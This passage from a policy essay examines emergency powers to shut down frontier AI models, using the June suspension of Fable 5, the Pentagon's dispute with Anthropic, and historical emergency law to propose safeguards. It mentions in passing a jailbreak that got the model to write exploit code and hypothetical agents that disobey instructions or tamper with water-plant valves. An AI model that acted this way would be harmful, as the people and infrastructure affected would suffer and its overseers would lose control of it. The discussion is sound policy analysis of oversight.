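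The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and used export controls to block the model for Americans too. That fits what an official had told Axios, that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, because a user's nationality has little to do with whether they can break into a government network.

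Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

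The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what officials had required of Anthropic. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

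Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests. The company also promised the government early access to future models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for official tests.

Anthropic says the order achieved very little, because several weaker models found the same flaws and all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, e was close to zero, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government could answer that one jailbreak suggested there might be others, and that a better one would give an attacker the use of Fable, which was far more capable than Haiku. Officials would have needed evidence of such a jailbreak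 to support that argument, and they have not published any.

Transformer found it hard to tell whether the decision was an honest mistake, a reasonable precaution or an act of hostility towards a company the administration was already fighting in court. Officials published neither test results nor a threshold for withdrawing a model, so outsiders could not check the decision against either.

The effects reached other companies. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The executive order of 2 June behind the voluntary testing framework had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system.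 He notes that the administration had not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute helped to test Fable before release.

Conner had described the dangers in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under secret rules, a president could let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the centre is a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, also calls the arrangement a de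 facto involuntary licensing regime.

H.R. 9917 would not necessarily have prevented any of this. Amazon's researchers were testing the model and it did what they asked, so there was probably no covered incident. The bill also leaves export controls in place, so officials could avoid any safeguards it contains by using whichever law had the fewest. The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants disclosure and court review to apply "regardless of the authority used".

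### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The court fight concerned military use of Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise military systems.

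On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her finding that "this appears to be classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the Pentagon had praised and thoroughly vetted Anthropic before the dispute became public. According to Chambers, she also found that Anthropic would probably succeed in arguing that the government had denied it due process and had not followed the procedure Congress required.

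In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

However, the Pentagon had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the other one in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling, the latest in the dispute, supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and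 was considering further review.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because an official can have a plausible security reason and a bad motive at the same time. But H.R. 9917 would send challenges to the D.C. Circuit, and appeals courts usually review an agency's decision on the agency's own written record without hearing witnesses, so a company that suspected retaliation would have trouble proving it. Congress could let a district court take evidence whenever a company makes a credible claim of retaliation, while the order stays in force for a few days.

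### Emergencies that outlast their cause

Congress had a similar debate in 2010. Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed letting the president declare a national cyber emergency and, through a new centre in the Department of Homeland Security, order the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Critics called it an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that the president already had a cruder power under the Communications Act of 1934, which lets him close communications facilities if he proclaims a state or threat of war. Lieu and Moran now make much the same argument about export controls.

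The 2010 bill was more careful than H.R. 9917 in at least two respects. Its emergencies would end after 30 days unless the president extended them, and the measures had to be the least disruptive ones feasible. It was still seen as a way to shut down the internet, and that reputation got worse in January 2011, when Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. The senators reintroduced their bill the next month with a sentence stating that nobody in the government could use it to shut down the internet. Neither version became law. Legislators who want an emergency power to survive public suspicion would do well to state its limits in the first version of the bill.

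Expiry dates alone have a poor record of ending emergencies. In 1973, a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renew most emergencies, and more than 40 are now in force. The one Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage, was still in force more than 45 years later, although the hostages came home in January 1981.

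The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. It has succeeded once, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency in 2023. This record suggests that an expiry date does little to limit an emergency if the official who declared it can also renew it. It does not prove that presidents have kept emergencies in force against Congress's wishes, because most of those that remain support economic sanctions that Congress is content to leave alone.

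### Ackerman against Posner and Vermeule

Legal scholars had a larger version of this dispute after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), Bruce Ackerman of Yale argued that governments need extraordinary powers after a terrorist attack, to prevent a second one and to reassure the public. He feared that each attack would lead to permanent laws that reduced freedom a little further, and thought a separate, temporary emergency regime would be safer.

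Under Ackerman's scheme, the president could act alone for only a week or two. After that the emergency would lapse unless a majority of Congress approved it for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%, which he called a "supermajoritarian escalator". A small minority could therefore eventually end any emergency. To give that minority the information it would need, Ackerman also wanted opposition members to control the oversight committees. He doubted that judges would stand up to a president in the first days after an attack.

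Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule replied to this kind of proposal in several works, including their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They argue that every government trades some liberty for security, and that the right balance shifts when a threat grows. They say judges and legislators are slower than the executive in an emergency, know less and are no less prone to panic, so their interference is likely to make decisions worse. They deny that emergency powers only ever grow, and point out that Americans recovered most of their liberties after past wars. In their view, presidents answer mainly to voters and public opinion.

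Much of the disagreement depends on whether the executive knows more. In counterterrorism it usually does, because the intelligence agencies work for it. In an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's servers, and in June the developer appears to have understood the jailbreak better than the officials did. That weakens the case for deferring to the executive on technical facts, though not on intelligence about matters such as a foreign theft of weights. Voters also cannot punish the executive for actions they don't know about, and the administration had kept its framework for frontier models secret.

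Posner and Vermeule are more convincing about the first few hours, when neither a judge nor Congress could gather the facts in time. Ackerman's scheme also allows for this, so the two sides disagree mainly about what should happen after the first week.

Congress would need to change his escalator before applying it to AI, because legislators voting on whether one company's product could return to the market would hear from its rivals, customers and donors. A judge could instead decide on individual orders, while Congress voted on whether the power itself should continue. If a model was still dangerous after six months, the danger would no longer be an emergency, and a permanent restriction should have to meet the requirements of ordinary law.

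### Hidden incidents, forged orders and speech

Some critics worry that companies would hide incidents if reporting one might get a product shut down. A rough calculation supports this worry. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a report would lead to a shutdown costing it $200 million. Reporting then has an expected cost of $20 million. Under H.R. 9917, hiding the incident for 100 days could lead to fines of up to $200 million. If the company thinks its chance of being caught is less than 10%, it expects to save money by hiding the incident.

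Larger fines would help, and so would making reports less risky for the sender. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes, and it waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports promptly. Congress could similarly protect AI companies from fines for what they report. But it could not promise that a report would never lead to an order, since officials would need the report most when the danger was greatest.

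Moran introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Keeping the two laws apart could help, especially if reports went first to an office that could not issue orders.

Attackers might also use the shutdown channel. A hostile state that gained control of it could switch off the AI in a country's hospitals and banks without breaking into each one. Outsiders have got into systems built for officials before. In 2024, American investigators found that Chinese hackers had entered phone companies' networks and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

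H.R. 9917 avoids the worst version of this risk because the government would have no shutdown control of its own. The Secretary would send an order, and the company would carry it out using controls it already needs to run its servers. A forged order is a more likely danger. In 2021, hackers posing as police officers sent fake emergency requests to Apple and Meta and obtained customers' data. A company could guard against this by accepting only digitally signed orders, calling back on a number agreed beforehand, and requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown. These checks would take minutes, and the bill's rules should require them.

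Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, argues that the logs, monitors and switches needed to restrain machines would also serve a tyrant well, and that no single authority should hold them. But Ryoji Morii, a company founder quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, warns that authority spread too widely is useless in an emergency. These concerns can apply at different times, so one official could have the power to order a short pause, while a longer shutdown could require the agreement of others.

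The remaining objection is that a shutdown restricts speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Users also have an interest in receiving a model's output, whether or not its weights are speech.

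An order to stop an agent from opening valves at a water plant restricts conduct, so a court would have little reason to treat it as censorship. But almost any court would consider it censorship to order a chatbot withdrawn because of its answers about an election. The June directive falls between these cases because the feared harm was that Fable would explain software flaws, information that both defenders and attackers use.

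American courts already have rules for officials who stop speech before a trial. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and either allow the film or go to court quickly, and that the court must rule promptly. Congress could apply those rules to any order that restricts what a model may tell people. It could also forbid the Secretary to demand any change to a model's answers that is unrelated to the incident. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand such changes as a condition of releasing a model.

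### Seven safeguards

H.R. 9917 and NC12 each contain some of the usual protections, but neither contains all of them.

| Safeguard | H.R. 9917 (July draft) | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard of proof | No, the Secretary "determines" | Yes, reasonable grounds to believe |
| Automatic expiry | No | No |
| Court review within days | Review, but no deadline for a ruling | Review, but with a gap for companies that obey |
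| Independent technical finding | No | No |
| Publication | A report to Congress, with no deadline | A report to Parliament within a week |
| Compensation | No | The High Court may order it in some cases |
| Drills | No | Yes |

A stated standard of proof would stop officials from acting on a hunch and give a court a test to apply. Mike Litvinenko, another founder quoted by TechRound, wants the power to sit with a public body that has "a clear evidentiary standard and court oversight". The Secretary should have to give evidence that the event is real, that it would cause the expected harm, and that the order would reduce that harm. An official could have excellent evidence that an agent had disobeyed an instruction and none that it would do $100 billion of damage. In June, the government would have had to explain under such a standard why withdrawing Fable would help when other models could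 find the same flaws. A standard is weaker against bad faith, because an official can always cite secret intelligence.

Automatic expiry guards against both mistakes and misuse because officials have to justify the order again after the panic has passed. Fourteen days would be a reasonable limit for a full shutdown. That is the usual limit on a temporary restraining order and a little shorter than the 18 days the June controls lasted. The history of national emergencies suggests that someone other than the Secretary should decide on any renewal. A dangerous model might come back into use only because a court was busy, so a judge should be able to extend the order for a few days while considering the evidence.

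Courts can move quickly enough to make this realistic. In June 1971, a judge temporarily stopped the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later, even though the case involved thousands of pages of classified material. H.R. 9917 sets no deadline for the court, so Congress should add one, perhaps seven days for a first ruling on whether the order stays in force. Judges are better at spotting retaliation than at reading an agent's logs. They may also defer to the government when it invokes national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in September.

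An independent technical finding would supply the technical expertise that judges lack. It might have made the biggest difference in June, because examiners could have tried the Amazon prompts on other models in a day or two and learned whether Fable was unusual. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did test Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the centre found both extremely strong. But the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, and its staff would find it awkward to tell their own Secretary that an order was baseless. Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to send its finding to the court as well as to the Secretary. Britain's AI Security Institute would need similar protection because it is also part of the government.

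H.R. 9917 already makes orders partly public, because the company must tell its users about them. Users would learn that the model was off but not necessarily why, since the Secretary's report goes only to Congress. The department should publish the legal ground, the kind of evidence and the expected length of the order within a day or two, and its full reasons within a month, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would deter misuse better than it would prevent mistakes, which happen before anything is published. NC12's weekly deadline is better, although a minister could still give Parliament an explanation with very little detail.

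Without compensation, the government bears almost none of C, so officials may give too little weight to it. The sums could be large. A model earning $10 billion a year would lose:

$10 billion × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $490 million

over a shutdown as long as June's. American law probably would not require payment. In 1952, the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies whose depots in Manila the army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Congress could choose to be more generous, as Ackerman was when he proposed paying people whom the state had wrongly detained. But paying every company would reward carelessness, and fear of a huge bill might make a Secretary hesitate during a real attack. A fairer rule would pay only when a court finds that the order had no reasonable basis, and would include hospitals and other customers, who had even less control over the model than its developer did.

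Drills are different because they improve the order itself. A company that has practised can act faster, which raises e, and a hospital that has practised working without the model loses less, which lowers C. In the first example, halving C would reduce the threshold from 2% to 1%, so more orders would be worth giving. That helps when the Secretary is honest, but it also makes the power easier to abuse, because a less disruptive shutdown provokes less resistance. Drills also show whether staff would spot a forged order. Congress could follow NC12 and require drills, with one full exercise a year that includes the telephone calls, the signatures and a few hospitals.
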